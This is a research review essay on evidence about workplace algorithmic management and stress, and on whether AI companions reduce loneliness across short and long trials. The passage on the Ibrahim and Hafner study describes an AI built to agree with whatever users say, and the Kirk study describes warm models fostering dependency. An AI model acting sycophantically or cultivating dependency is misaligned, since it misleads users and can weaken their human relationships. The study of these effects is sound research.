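Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues grouped workers by the combination of practices they were subject to, then compared each group's stress with that of people who use digital tools at work but are neither monitored nor managed by them. The differences below are in standard deviations, and the adjusted figures control for country, sector, occupation, age, income and several other characteristics.

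| Practices | Share of EU workers | Difference in stress | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All main forms of monitoring and management together | 2% | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Tracking of location plus instructions from software, as in transport | 7% | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| Monitoring of computer activity plus automated evaluation, as in finance | 9% | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Milder combinations | 42% | +0.03 | +0.04 |

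The difference for the office combination is indistinguishable from zero. Even the largest difference is modest. If stress is normally distributed, a random worker subject to every practice would be more stressed than one subject to none about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the practices made no difference. Averaged across all workers whom software monitors or manages, the adjusted difference in stress is only about 0.04 standard deviations. Autonomy differed more. Workers subject to every practice had 0.30 standard deviations less say over the order, pace and content of their tasks.

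Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) examined each practice in the same survey separately. Software that regulates how or how fast people carry out a task was most strongly linked to a loss of discretion and more intense work. Stress was higher overall among people managed by software, and being subject to several practices at once tended to make the outcomes worse.

Eurofound singles out monitoring as the worst practice, while Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani single out direction. The two surveys may differ partly because Eurofound did not treat setting the pace of work as a separate practice. Its task allocation category covers which job a person gets next, and software can assign that job without setting how quickly the person must finish it. Eurofound also found that employees managed by software were more likely to say that performance targets set their speed, so some of what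 it attributes to monitoring may come from the targets that monitoring is used to enforce.

### Why the forecasts can't simply be subtracted

Although 81% of Americans expected workers to feel inappropriately watched and the average European worker managed by software is barely more stressed than others, these findings don't establish that people are far too pessimistic. The 81% is the share of Americans who made the prediction, and someone who made it could still expect only a third of workers to feel that way. A worker can also feel inappropriately watched without feeling more stressed.

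American and European firms also use the software differently. Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports an OECD survey in which 67% of American firms used software to sanction workers, compared with 4% in Europe. Americans who expect monitoring to be unpleasant may therefore be right about the monitoring in their own country.

In June 2026, pollsters for the South Korean campaign group Gapjil 119 asked 1,000 workers questions closer to Pew's, about their experience of being watched through cameras, phone apps and other electronic monitoring. Kim (2026), in *43% of Workers Feel Pressure and Fatigue from Electronic Surveillance*, reports that 42.8% had felt pressure from being watched or more stress and fatigue. Almost a third had kept worrying about work or monitoring after going home, and 48.1% had been careful about what they said to colleagues. If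 some of the 1,000 had never been monitored, the shares among those who had would be higher. So the distress is common, although a campaign group chose the questions and the poll didn't compare workers' feelings with how they felt before being monitored.

People's ranking of the practices is easier to check than their overall level of alarm. Pew's respondents were right to object most to tracking movements, at least if the European results carry over, because location tracking combined with instructions from software was linked to more stress. They may have worried too much about office computers, since the office combination was not linked to more stress. They were most relaxed about monitoring drivers, although transport is one of the sectors where the more stressful combination is most common. They were probably thinking of safety, but a driver also has to follow the schedule and the route.

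### How the same app can help and harm

An average difference near zero can result from large effects that cancel out. The theory behind Eurofound's idea of job strain divides the features of a job into demands and resources. Software can add to both demands, such as time pressure, and resources, such as knowing what the boss wants.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on food-delivery drivers in Chongqing who worked for Meituan and Ele.me, China's two largest delivery platforms. In the first month, the drivers rated how closely the app controlled their work. A month later, they rated their workload, their time pressure, the quality of the feedback they got and how clear their role was. A month after that, they rated their job satisfaction and emotional exhaustion. All the scales ran from 1 to 5, and the analysis included 435 drivers.

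Drivers who reported more control also reported more of all four. The researchers estimated how much control affects satisfaction through each one by multiplying its association with control by its association with satisfaction. For feedback, one extra point of control went with 0.232 points better feedback, and each point of feedback went with 0.491 points more satisfaction, so the estimated effect through feedback is 0.232 × 0.491 = 0.114 points. The table gives the results for all four paths and their sums.

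| Path | Change in job satisfaction | Change in exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier workload | −0.034 | +0.038 |
| More time pressure | −0.038 | +0.046 |
| Better feedback | +0.114 | −0.047 |
| Clearer role | +0.056 | −0.032 |
| Sum | +0.098 | +0.005 |

Together, the four paths make drivers under closer control slightly more satisfied and leave their exhaustion almost unchanged. A survey that measured only workload and time pressure would have detected only the harmful effects.

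These figures can't establish that the app caused any of this, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The three surveys were spread over two months, but they measured each thing only once, and everyone was already using the app, so there is no before-and-after comparison. A driver who likes the job may also credit the app with useful feedback, which would inflate the largest number in the table. The researchers suspect that Chinese drivers accept control by an app as legitimate more readily than American drivers would, so the balance might be worse in the United States.

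Even so, the study suggests that forecasts may be gloomy because the demands, such as a countdown or a camera, are easy to imagine. Fewer people will think of how annoying it is to have a human boss who gives vague instructions and feedback once a year. Pew's survey may have encouraged this, because none of the six outcomes it asked about concerned clearer tasks or more useful feedback.

### Workers who quit before the survey

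Respondents to both European surveys answered once, while in their current jobs. The results may understate how much workers dislike being managed by software, because the people who hated it most may have already left. Studies that could check this, by surveying the same workers before and after software starts to monitor them or set their schedules, appear to be rare.

Suppose a warehouse employs 100 people, all of whom rate their job 7 out of 10. It then installs a program that sets the pace of work. Seventy workers mind it a little and lower their rating to 6.5, while the other 30 hate it and lower theirs to 4. The program has reduced average job satisfaction by 1.25 points, to 5.75.

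Within a year, 25 of the 30 unhappiest workers quit. The warehouse replaces them with 25 people who knew about the program when they applied, don't mind it and rate the job 8. A researcher who then surveys both warehouses gets these averages:

- with the program: (70 × 6.5 + 5 × 4 + 25 × 8) ÷ 100 = 6.75
- without the program: 7

The difference is −0.25, a fifth of the 1.25-point fall that the original workers experienced. Even if those workers had forecast this fall correctly, the researcher would conclude that they had exaggerated the harm fivefold.

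Surveying the leavers later would not be enough to correct this. Someone who has moved to a warehouse without the program and rates the new job 7 has recovered by getting away from the software rather than adapting to it. The researcher would need each leaver's last rating of the old job and a record of what they lost by quitting.

There are signs of this kind of sorting among people who work through online platforms. In a survey of almost 4,000 of them in 15 EU countries, software took screenshots or logged keystrokes for 57% of workers under 35 but only 38% of those aged 50 to 65. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026) suggests that older workers may use their experience and reputation to get work on less intrusive platforms. If so, a survey of workers still under close surveillance would mix many who tolerate it with many who have no better choice. In the delivery study, 146 of the 592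 drivers who answered the first questionnaire had dropped out by the third, and Zhang and colleagues do not report whether those drivers were unhappier than the ones who stayed.

Software can also look worse than it is because employers may introduce it mainly in jobs that were already unpleasant. In the AIM-WORK survey, workers subject to every practice earned much less than those subject to none, but the gap disappeared when people in similar jobs and countries were compared. The same adjustment reduced the difference in stress between the two groups by about a fifth. It can't account for differences the survey didn't measure, such as how harsh managers were before the software arrived.

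A company that introduces a program one site at a time could provide a much better test. Researchers could ask workers at every site how they expect to feel, then compare those who get the program early with those still waiting for it, much as Bessen and colleagues did with the earnings of Dutch workers. The comparison would have to include everyone who quits.

### Whether people get used to it

Without such studies, nobody can say with confidence whether dislike of algorithmic management fades or grows over time. Full-time workers in Pew's survey were more opposed to tracking than people without jobs, which could mean that people dislike monitoring more once they have experienced it. But full-time workers also have more to lose from it, and many people without jobs are retired. The finding that harm increases with the number of practices doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns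 how much software manages a person, not for how long.

The accuracy of people's forecasts probably depends on the software, since people adapt less to whatever keeps demanding their attention. Most workers probably forget within weeks about a card reader that records when they enter the building, but a headset that flags every missing "thank you" interrupts them all day. Forecasts of lasting irritation may therefore be too pessimistic for time recording and about right for software that sets the pace. This is an inference, but it is consistent with the European results, in which pace-setting had some of the strongest links with worse working conditions. The Korean workers who took their worries home also don't seem to have got used to being managed by software.

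The software can change while people are adapting to it. An employer with data on every task can raise the target once most workers reach it, so workers would have to adapt again each time. A survey in the first month could overstate how much workers will dislike the software later, because they have not yet adapted, or understate it, because the targets have not yet gone up.

### Whether a say in the software changes the result

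Several findings suggest that workers find algorithmic management easier to accept when they have some influence over it. In a Norwegian survey published by FEPS, a European policy foundation, workers associated it with less autonomy, heavier workloads, lower job satisfaction and more stress. They reported fewer of these problems in workplaces where employees were involved in decisions. But contented employees may be more inclined to say they have influence, and employers who listen to staff may also buy software that puts less pressure on them.

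Differences between countries support the same conclusion. In *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026) found that these practices were linked to worse job quality almost only in central and eastern EU countries. In western ones, the link was generally neutral. They attribute this difference to labor market institutions, including unions and employment law. The software may also be harsher in the east. In many central and eastern countries, between 5% and 10% of workers are subject to every form of monitoring and management at once, compared with 2% in the EU as a whole. Weak institutions could cause that too, which would make the two explanations hard to separate.

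Germany has less of the warehouse type of management than you would expect from its large manufacturing industry. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues cite case studies in which German works councils, elected bodies that represent a firm's employees, limited what employers could monitor. Across the EU, however, workplaces with a union had slightly more algorithmic management than those without, so representation does not always stop employers from using the software, though it may influence how they use it.

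The most direct evidence comes from an OECD experiment in three German firms. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that consulting workers improved the quality of their jobs while preserving productivity gains. An experiment is more convincing than a survey because it changes the consultation itself. But this one covered only three firms, and German workers are used to being consulted, so consultation might achieve less where employees expect their employer to ignore them.

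The legal scholars Aloisi and De Stefano want workers to bargain collectively over the design of such systems. They argue that telling workers about a program shortly before it arrives gives them no real influence. Talks and a demonstration did little to prepare workers at the factory that installed its first robot in 1981. Workers who help choose the targets and decide what the software records would know much more about their future jobs, so their forecasts should improve, and the jobs should too.

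## AI companions: expected and actual feelings after a conversation

AI companions are chatbots used for friendship, emotional support or romance. People choose whether to talk to one, whereas workers seldom choose the software that manages them. As a result, people who expect little from an AI companion seldom find out whether they were right.

### What the public expects

More Americans expect chatbots to hurt people who use them for loneliness than to help them. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Of these, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt such users, 19% said they do more to help, and 27% were not sure. Opinion was more evenly divided about using chatbots for stress, with 29% saying they do more to hurt and 22% saying they do more to help.

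In Pew's survey, adults under 30 were the most pessimistic about loneliness, with 49% expecting harm, although they are more likely than older people to use chatbots for emotional support. Young adults were more optimistic than older people in a survey of nearly 10,000 people in six large economies. According to Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026), almost half of them thought AI romantic companionship would improve human happiness over the next decade, compared with a quarter of people aged 55 and over. The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because young adults in Pew's were also more likely to say that chatbots help with loneliness (23%, compared with 11% of people aged 65 and over). In that older group, 40% were not sure.

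Pew's question was about other people and did not specify a period. Someone who says chatbots hurt lonely people may still expect those people to feel better right after a conversation but be worse off a year later. In *The Moral Threshold of AI Companionship and Desired Governance*, McStay and Bakir (2025) found both views among 2,073 British adults, who saw some potential for AI companions to reduce loneliness but worried about emotional dependency.

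People report milder effects on themselves. Verasight surveyed 496 Americans for *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026). Among the 60% who had ever used a chatbot, about 75% reported no change in their own loneliness, 17% an improvement and 8% a deterioration. Improvement was therefore about twice as common as deterioration, whereas twice as many people in Pew's survey expected harm as benefit. But most of Verasight's users were probably not looking for company. According to Pew figures reported by The Next Web (2026), only 10% of Americans use chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

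Expectations also differ between people who seek out an AI and people who don't. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) compared heavy users of the companion app Replika with heavy users of ChatGPT and found that the Replika users viewed AI more positively. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,894 people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose a chatbot or a stranger to share it with. On average, people expected the stranger to be more supportive but also more judgmental. Even those who chose the chatbot expected slightly more emotional support from a human. They differed from the rest mainly in expecting the chatbot to judge them less, keep their secrets better and give better advice.

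### A 15-minute conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of such forecasts. In April 2023, the researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with an AI called Jessie, which ran on a version of the language model GPT-3. Others chatted with another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. The researchers told a fifth group that they would chat with a person, but gave them the AI.

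Beforehand, participants rated whether they would feel less or more lonely afterwards, and less or more connected, on 100-point scales from "definitely less" to "definitely more". After the 15 minutes, they rated how they felt on the same scales. The researchers reversed the connection ratings and averaged them with the loneliness ratings, so a lower score is better.

People who chatted with the AI expected a score of 43.56 and reported 34.46. These scores measure change in loneliness, not its level. If the middle of the scale means no change, the group expected to feel slightly less lonely and actually felt considerably less lonely. The table reverses the sign of the prediction error, so a negative number again means the forecast was too pessimistic.

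| Activity | People | Expected | Reported | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 43.56 | 34.46 | −9.10 |
| Chatting with an AI they took for a person | 32 | 37.72 | 25.64 | −12.08 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 36.32 | 32.91 | −3.41 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 45.05 | 36.81 | −8.24 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 61.18 | 63.71 | +2.53 |

The errors for chatting with a person and for doing nothing were not statistically significant, but the groups are too small to show that people misjudge chatbots and not each other. Judging from the reported test results, the true error could plausibly be from about −13.5 to −4.7 for the AI and from −11 to +4 for a person, so the two errors could easily be the same size.

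The underestimate also doesn't seem to be specific to AI, since people were almost as wrong about YouTube. Those who believed they were talking to a person made the largest error, which prejudice against machines can't explain. But that group includes only the 37% who believed the deception, and people who were enjoying the conversation may have been more inclined to believe their partner was human.

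De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may be unfamiliar with AI companions or assume that a chatbot can't understand them. They also cite research in which people underestimated how receptive strangers would be to a deep conversation.

People may also imagine a different kind of chatbot from the one they will use. In a later experiment with almost 1,400 people, researchers gave GPT-4 different instructions and measured loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after a 15-minute conversation. Loneliness fell by 8.73 points with a caring companion and by 2.10 with a formal assistant, but did not fall with a program that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Someone who has used only customer-service bots might accurately predict how they would feel after talking to one, yet be far too pessimistic about a companion.

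One weakness of the 15-minute experiment is that the researchers excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited for failing comprehension checks. Most of these people had failed a confusing question about the order of the survey, and the results stayed significant when the researchers put them back in. A more serious weakness is that participants rated the change in their own feelings only 15 minutes after forecasting it on the same scale, and some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Among those who chatted with the AI, scores on a separate measure of loneliness fell from 33.51 to 26.75, but nobody had forecast their score on it.

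### A week of conversations

A year later, De Freitas and colleagues collected forecasts and reports on the same loneliness scale, this time forecasts from one group and reports from another. The 246 people in the first group saw a screenshot of the app and imagined using it for 15 minutes a day. In one sitting, they predicted how lonely they would feel before and after each of seven daily conversations. Another 314 people actually had the conversations, with a version of Jessie that ran on GPT-4 and could remember earlier chats.

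The forecasters predicted an average drop of 4.37 points per conversation, but the users experienced a drop of 5.91. The forecasters therefore underestimated the relief by 1.54 points, or about a quarter.

This gap may be due to chance. One comparison gave a p-value of .003, meaning that a gap this large would arise only about three times in 1,000 if the groups did not really differ. But the researchers treated all 3,920 answers as though they came from different people, when 560 people had given seven answers each.

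But one person's answers are not independent. Someone who gets a lot of relief on Monday will tend to get a lot on Tuesday, and someone who fills in seven forecasts in a row will probably write a similar number each time. In the extreme case, where each person gave the same answer every day, the last six answers would add no information, and the true margin of error would be √7, or about 2.6, times as wide as the one calculated in the pooled comparison.

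De Freitas and colleagues also ran a model that accounts for repeated answers by giving each person their own baseline. The estimated gap was similar, at 1.72 points, but not significant (p = .174). The implied margin of error is about 2.4 times as wide as in the pooled comparison, so people might have underestimated the relief by as much as 4.2 points or overestimated it by 0.8. This model is the better test, so the week-long study doesn't establish that people were too pessimistic. Users' relief exceeded the forecast on all seven days, but never significantly, and the seven results aren't independent because the same people took part each day.

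The *Journal of Consumer Research* version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), renumbers the experiments, so the 15-minute test, formerly Study 3, is now Study 2, and the week-long test, formerly Study 4, is now Study 3. Its abstract mentions the underestimate only for the single conversation. It also describes the benefit over the week as "momentary reductions in loneliness", which is more careful than the working paper's wording and leaves open whether the relief adds up over weeks.

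### Familiarity, payment and dropping out

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the error may have shrunk between the two experiments because ChatGPT had raised people's expectations. Their samples give this little support, since 66% of participants had experience with chatbots in 2023 but only 36% did in 2024, although people can also learn what chatbots can do from the news. The experiments also used different scales and designs, either of which could account for the change.

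The people who dropped out of the week-long study could matter more. Of the 406 people assigned to chat every day, 92 (23%) did not finish, and the main analysis leaves them out. The forecasters answered only once, so they could not drop out partway. If the 92 would have felt 0.9 points lonelier after each conversation than before it, the average relief across all 406 would have been 4.37 points, the same as the forecast. The researchers found similar results when they included the dropouts, but they had no data for the conversations that never took place.

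Participants got a dollar per session and a $15 bonus for completing the week, which probably kept some people in the study who would otherwise have given up on the chatbot. Someone who downloads an app and finds it dull has no such reason to continue. But paying participants also brings in people who would never have sought out a chatbot, and a survey of companion app users would miss them.

However, most of them were not especially lonely. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's summary of a seminar by De Freitas, reports that lonelier people gained more. Some of that difference may be a statistical artifact, since people who feel unusually lonely at the first measurement tend to feel less lonely at the next, whatever they do in between. Forecasts may still be least accurate for the loneliest people.

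### People who wanted to talk to a human

Shi and colleagues then ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned participants to a five-minute text conversation with either a chatbot or another participant, regardless of which listener they had chosen. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other used Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent model. The chatbots and human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

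The 529 people who talked to a chatbot rated it 1.07 points more supportive than they had expected, a large difference of 0.91 standard deviations. Human listeners were about as supportive as people had expected. The 15-minute experiment showed the same pattern, but this sample was much larger and the chatbots were better, so familiarity with AI probably hasn't stopped people from underestimating how supportive chatbots will be.

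Although the chatbot pleasantly surprised people, only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. Talking to it made people more willing to choose it in future, including those who had wanted a human. Shi and colleagues compared beliefs about the listener rather than participants' forecasts of their own feelings, which can differ because a person can find a chatbot surprisingly kind without feeling any less lonely.

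In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited 46 people at places such as fairs and shopping venues to chat with a Replika companion for 15 minutes. Afterwards, most remained skeptical that it could be a companion. Participants rated its potential for a sense of connection at an average of 2.55 on a scale from 1 to 7. They might still have felt better after the chat, since people can enjoy a conversation without wanting a relationship.

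### Chatting compared with writing a journal

A chatbot might make people feel better only because it gets them to put their feelings into words. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* by comparing 334 people who chatted with an AI with 193 who wrote journal entries on the same topics, including gratitude, regret and depression. Participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100 after each topic. Those who chatted with the AI were happier after nine of the twelve topics, and the difference was largest for the most painful ones.

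The AI tended to match people's tone but to be more positive. On a scale from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), someone whose messages averaged 3 typically got replies averaging about 5.7. When people discussed painful topics, their messages became more positive as the conversation went on.

Heffner and colleagues relate happiness to what they call sentiment prediction errors:

sentiment prediction error = tone of a person's message − expected tone

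The sign is reversed from the earlier forecasts, so a positive error means that things went better than expected. The expected tone is a neutral 5 for the first message and the tone of that first message for every later one. The model then adds up the errors, weighting the first by 2.20, the average of the middle ones by 0.55 and the last by 0.97.

If someone describes a bad memory in a message with a tone of 2, then sends messages with tones of 4 and 6, the errors are −3, +2 and +4, and their weighted sum is −6.6 + 1.1 + 3.9 = −1.6. For a journal writer who stops after the first message, the sum is −6.6. The model therefore predicts that the person who chats will be happier than the one who journals, and it reproduced chatting's larger advantage on painful topics.

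However, the researchers inferred the "expected" tone from the text, and no participant made a forecast, so the result can't show that people underestimate chatbots. The direction of causation is also unclear, because a person who is cheering up for any reason will write more cheerful messages.

Time may explain part of the chatters' advantage. They rated their happiness after discussing a topic for about five minutes, while the journal writers rated theirs after about one minute and a dozen words. In the experiment by Levine and colleagues, much of the bad feeling from a sad story faded after a neutral two-minute video. Heffner and colleagues found that the chatters' first messages closely resembled the journal entries, so the difference arose later in the conversation, but either the AI's replies or the extra minutes could have caused it. A fairer comparison would give the journal writers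 five minutes as well. The advantage may also be short-lived, since UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that, over two weeks, chatting with a supportive AI eased students' loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal.

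## AI companions: effects over weeks and months

A person can feel less lonely after every conversation with an AI and still become lonelier over a month. Suppose someone's loneliness on a 100-point scale is 40 before the first chat and 34 after it. Four weeks later, it is 44 before a chat and 38 after. Each chat lowers loneliness by 6 points, about as much as in the week-long study by De Freitas and colleagues, but the person is 4 points lonelier than a month earlier. This could happen if the chats replace phone calls and dinners that used to keep loneliness down for the rest of the day. To detect this effect, researchers have to measure people's loneliness at the start and end of the month and compare them with similar people who talked to the AI less.

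### Twenty-eight days of personal conversations

The largest such test took place in France in early 2026. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, randomly assigned half of their participants to talk to an AI about their personal lives at least once a day for 28 days. This group could use any AI tool, keep the conversations as short as they wished, and discuss their day, feelings or worries. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports 12,365 participants in total.

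By the end, the people assigned to the conversations were lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with their lives than the control group. They ate more dinners alone, and Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time with friends and family. Yet they found the conversations pleasant, and on average rated them as more pleasant than the control group rated theirs. That comparison is weak because only people who had talked to an AI about personal matters could rate the experience, and those in the control group had done so by choice.

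The experiment is better evidence that the effects were harmful than that they were large. *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) assumed that 8,000 people would finish, enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If life satisfaction varies as much in France as in the German panel, that is about 0.1 points on the scale from 0 to 10, an eighth of the drop Germans reported in the first year after losing a job. In a study this large, a statistically significant effect can be too small for most people to notice.

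The comparison includes everyone assigned to the conversations, whether or not they had them, which keeps the two groups alike but dilutes the effect of having them. The control group could also talk to an AI about personal matters, so the experiment compares having more of these conversations with having fewer. Participants kept their own count of the days they had conversations, and the researchers never saw what was said.

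The plan allowed for a fifth of participants to drop out. In a pilot with 1,000 people, those assigned to the conversations were no more likely to leave than the others. The averages could still understate the harm if the unhappiest people left.

### Why pleasant conversations might do harm

Fréget and colleagues had not predicted whether talking to an AI would help people put their worries into words or keep them dwelling on their problems. Nor had they predicted whether it would give people the confidence to see friends or replace those friends. The results fit the worse possibility in both cases, but they do not show that the AI itself caused the dwelling, because the control group had no comparable daily task. Having to write about their worries in a notebook every day might also have made people feel worse.

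Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that an AI may sometimes reinforce a person's grievance and leave them slightly less inclined to go out or call someone. The study's *Questionnaire* asked people who had discussed a conflict with an AI whether it seemed to take their side.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas with an AI over three weeks or had no conversations with one. One version of the AI agreed with whatever people said, another stayed neutral and a third challenged them. People with the agreeable version rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version.

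The better explanation for this difference is that people began to judge their friends against the AI. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, but in the agreeable group this gap was only 0.13 points. The agreeable group did not feel significantly less understood by their friends than before. Grievances don't seem to explain the difference. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable AI about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more.

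Unlike the conversations in France, the agreeable AI did not reduce the time people spent with others. But this result comes from comparing versions of the AI with each other, so it would not show a reduction that every version caused equally.

### Liking a chatbot less and wanting it more

People can want something more while enjoying it less, as some smokers do with cigarettes. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues looked for this pattern by asking 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

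The researchers controlled how warm the AI was by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern of numbers, called a steering vector, in the language model's internal activity. Adding it made the model joke, express emotions and take a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. Participants could not easily talk the model out of its assigned manner, as they might have done with written instructions. Each person got one of five settings, from coldest to warmest, and discussed either personal matters or British politics.

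In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the warm models fell by about 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. A company that tests its chatbot in single conversations would therefore overestimate how much users will like a warm one after repeated use.

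Participants grew more attached to the warm models even as they enjoyed them less. Each week, they rated how sad they felt that the conversations had ended. These ratings averaged 6 points higher for the warm models and rose over the month in every group, fastest with the warm models. People who had used a warm model were also almost 6 points more interested in finding AI companionship in the future, though their sense that the AI understood them declined.

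Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the AI. Some of it may therefore have been a reaction to the study ending rather than the result of attachment that had built up over the month.

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the AI more over time but liked it less. But a quarter of participants would have fitted this pattern if wanting and liking had each gone up or down at random. The comparison between warm and cold models is better evidence because chance affects both groups equally. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person fitted the pattern.

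None of this improved people's well-being. After four weeks, emotional health was about the same with warm and cold models (within about 0.05 standard deviations), and social health did not differ significantly either. Warm models put people in a slightly better mood right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who had discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed politics.

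To see whether that meant the personal conversations did harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with another 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. People who had discussed personal matters for a month were no worse off than this group, and people who had discussed politics were better off. The researchers therefore suggest that the personal conversations were a missed opportunity more than a harm. But they had not randomly assigned people to have one conversation or a month of them, so this conclusion is less certain than the comparison between topics.

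### A chatbot, a journal or another student

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI that also varied what people talked about. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some used text and others used one of two voices. The researchers assigned personal topics to some people and impersonal ones to others, and let the rest choose.

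Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did the time people spent socializing. But everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused the changes. The same problem affects a New York pilot program that Osmonbekov mentions, in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

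Fang and colleagues also found that the people who spent the most time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, even after allowing for how lonely they were at the start. This doesn't establish that heavy use causes loneliness, because participants chose how long to talk, and a lonely month might have led some of them to talk for longer.

The evidence on assigned topics is firmer. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, though they also tended to become less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. So in the French, British and MIT trials, people assigned to talk about themselves did slightly worse than the comparison groups. The harm may come partly from having to discuss one's personal life every day, whether with a person or a chatbot.

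In a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia, first-year students texted a chatbot, texted another student or wrote a short journal entry every day. The researchers told the chatbot to listen actively and be a supportive friend, according to 404 Media, and students sent it eight to ten messages a day, about as many as other students sent to a human partner. UBC Psychology reports that the chatbot eased negative mood more than the journal did, but only the students who texted another student became less lonely.

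The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people also need to give support, which a chatbot doesn't need. A simpler explanation is that the trial may have compared a chatbot to the beginning of a friendship between classmates, which is a harder test than comparing it to a conversation. According to a summary by Metko, the human partners met in person at the start. The students with human partners were also the most likely to keep texting after the study ended. The researchers warn that their results do not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

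Results from other trials also differ. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no overall effect compared with a control group. They note that lonely people are more likely to see human traits in an AI, so an average effect of zero could hide different effects on different people.

PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a more encouraging trial with 120 severely lonely college students. Those assigned to Replika followed a detailed plan that included sharing their emotions, completing psychological assessments and getting help with their studies. This plan was closer to a support program than to ordinary chatting, and the students had much more room for improvement than most people.

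### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of taking AI away from 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. A program in their browsers blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other.

The people who went two weeks without AI became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the control group. If loneliness is normally distributed, a random person from the group without AI would be less lonely than a random person from the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The group without AI also saw people in person more often and felt better supported. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change measurably.

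Hardly any of the participants had been using ChatGPT as a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. In their comments afterwards, some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would normally have asked the AI. Using an assistant can therefore reduce contact with other people without anyone intending it, because the assistant answers questions that would otherwise have started a conversation.

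The people without AI got an $80 bonus for completing the two weeks, while the control group got $5.71. This probably explains why 26% of the control group dropped out, compared with 14% of the others. The results were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but people paid $80 may also have felt obliged to report some benefit. About a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had used an AI at some point despite the block.

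The difference in loneliness was still 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the block ended. The people who had gone without AI said they were using it less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records some of them shared did not show a significant difference. They may have kept up their new contact with other people. Almost 30% of the original participants did not answer this last survey, so the lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one.

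### People who choose a companion for themselves

In most of these trials, researchers decided who would talk to an AI and about what, but most people who use AI companions sought them out. Surveys can follow these people for longer. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months. They asked how often people had used chatbots for advice on life decisions, regular social conversation or companionship, and how emotionally isolated they felt. The results suggest that lonely people who turn to chatbots may become lonelier.

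But someone whose marriage is failing might start talking to a chatbot in March and be lonelier by July because of the divorce rather than the chatbot. Also, only 979 participants, fewer than half, completed all four surveys.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas. They reached 439 of them again about a year later, and 108 of these had stopped using the app. Those who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and people with heavy use at that point had lower well-being.

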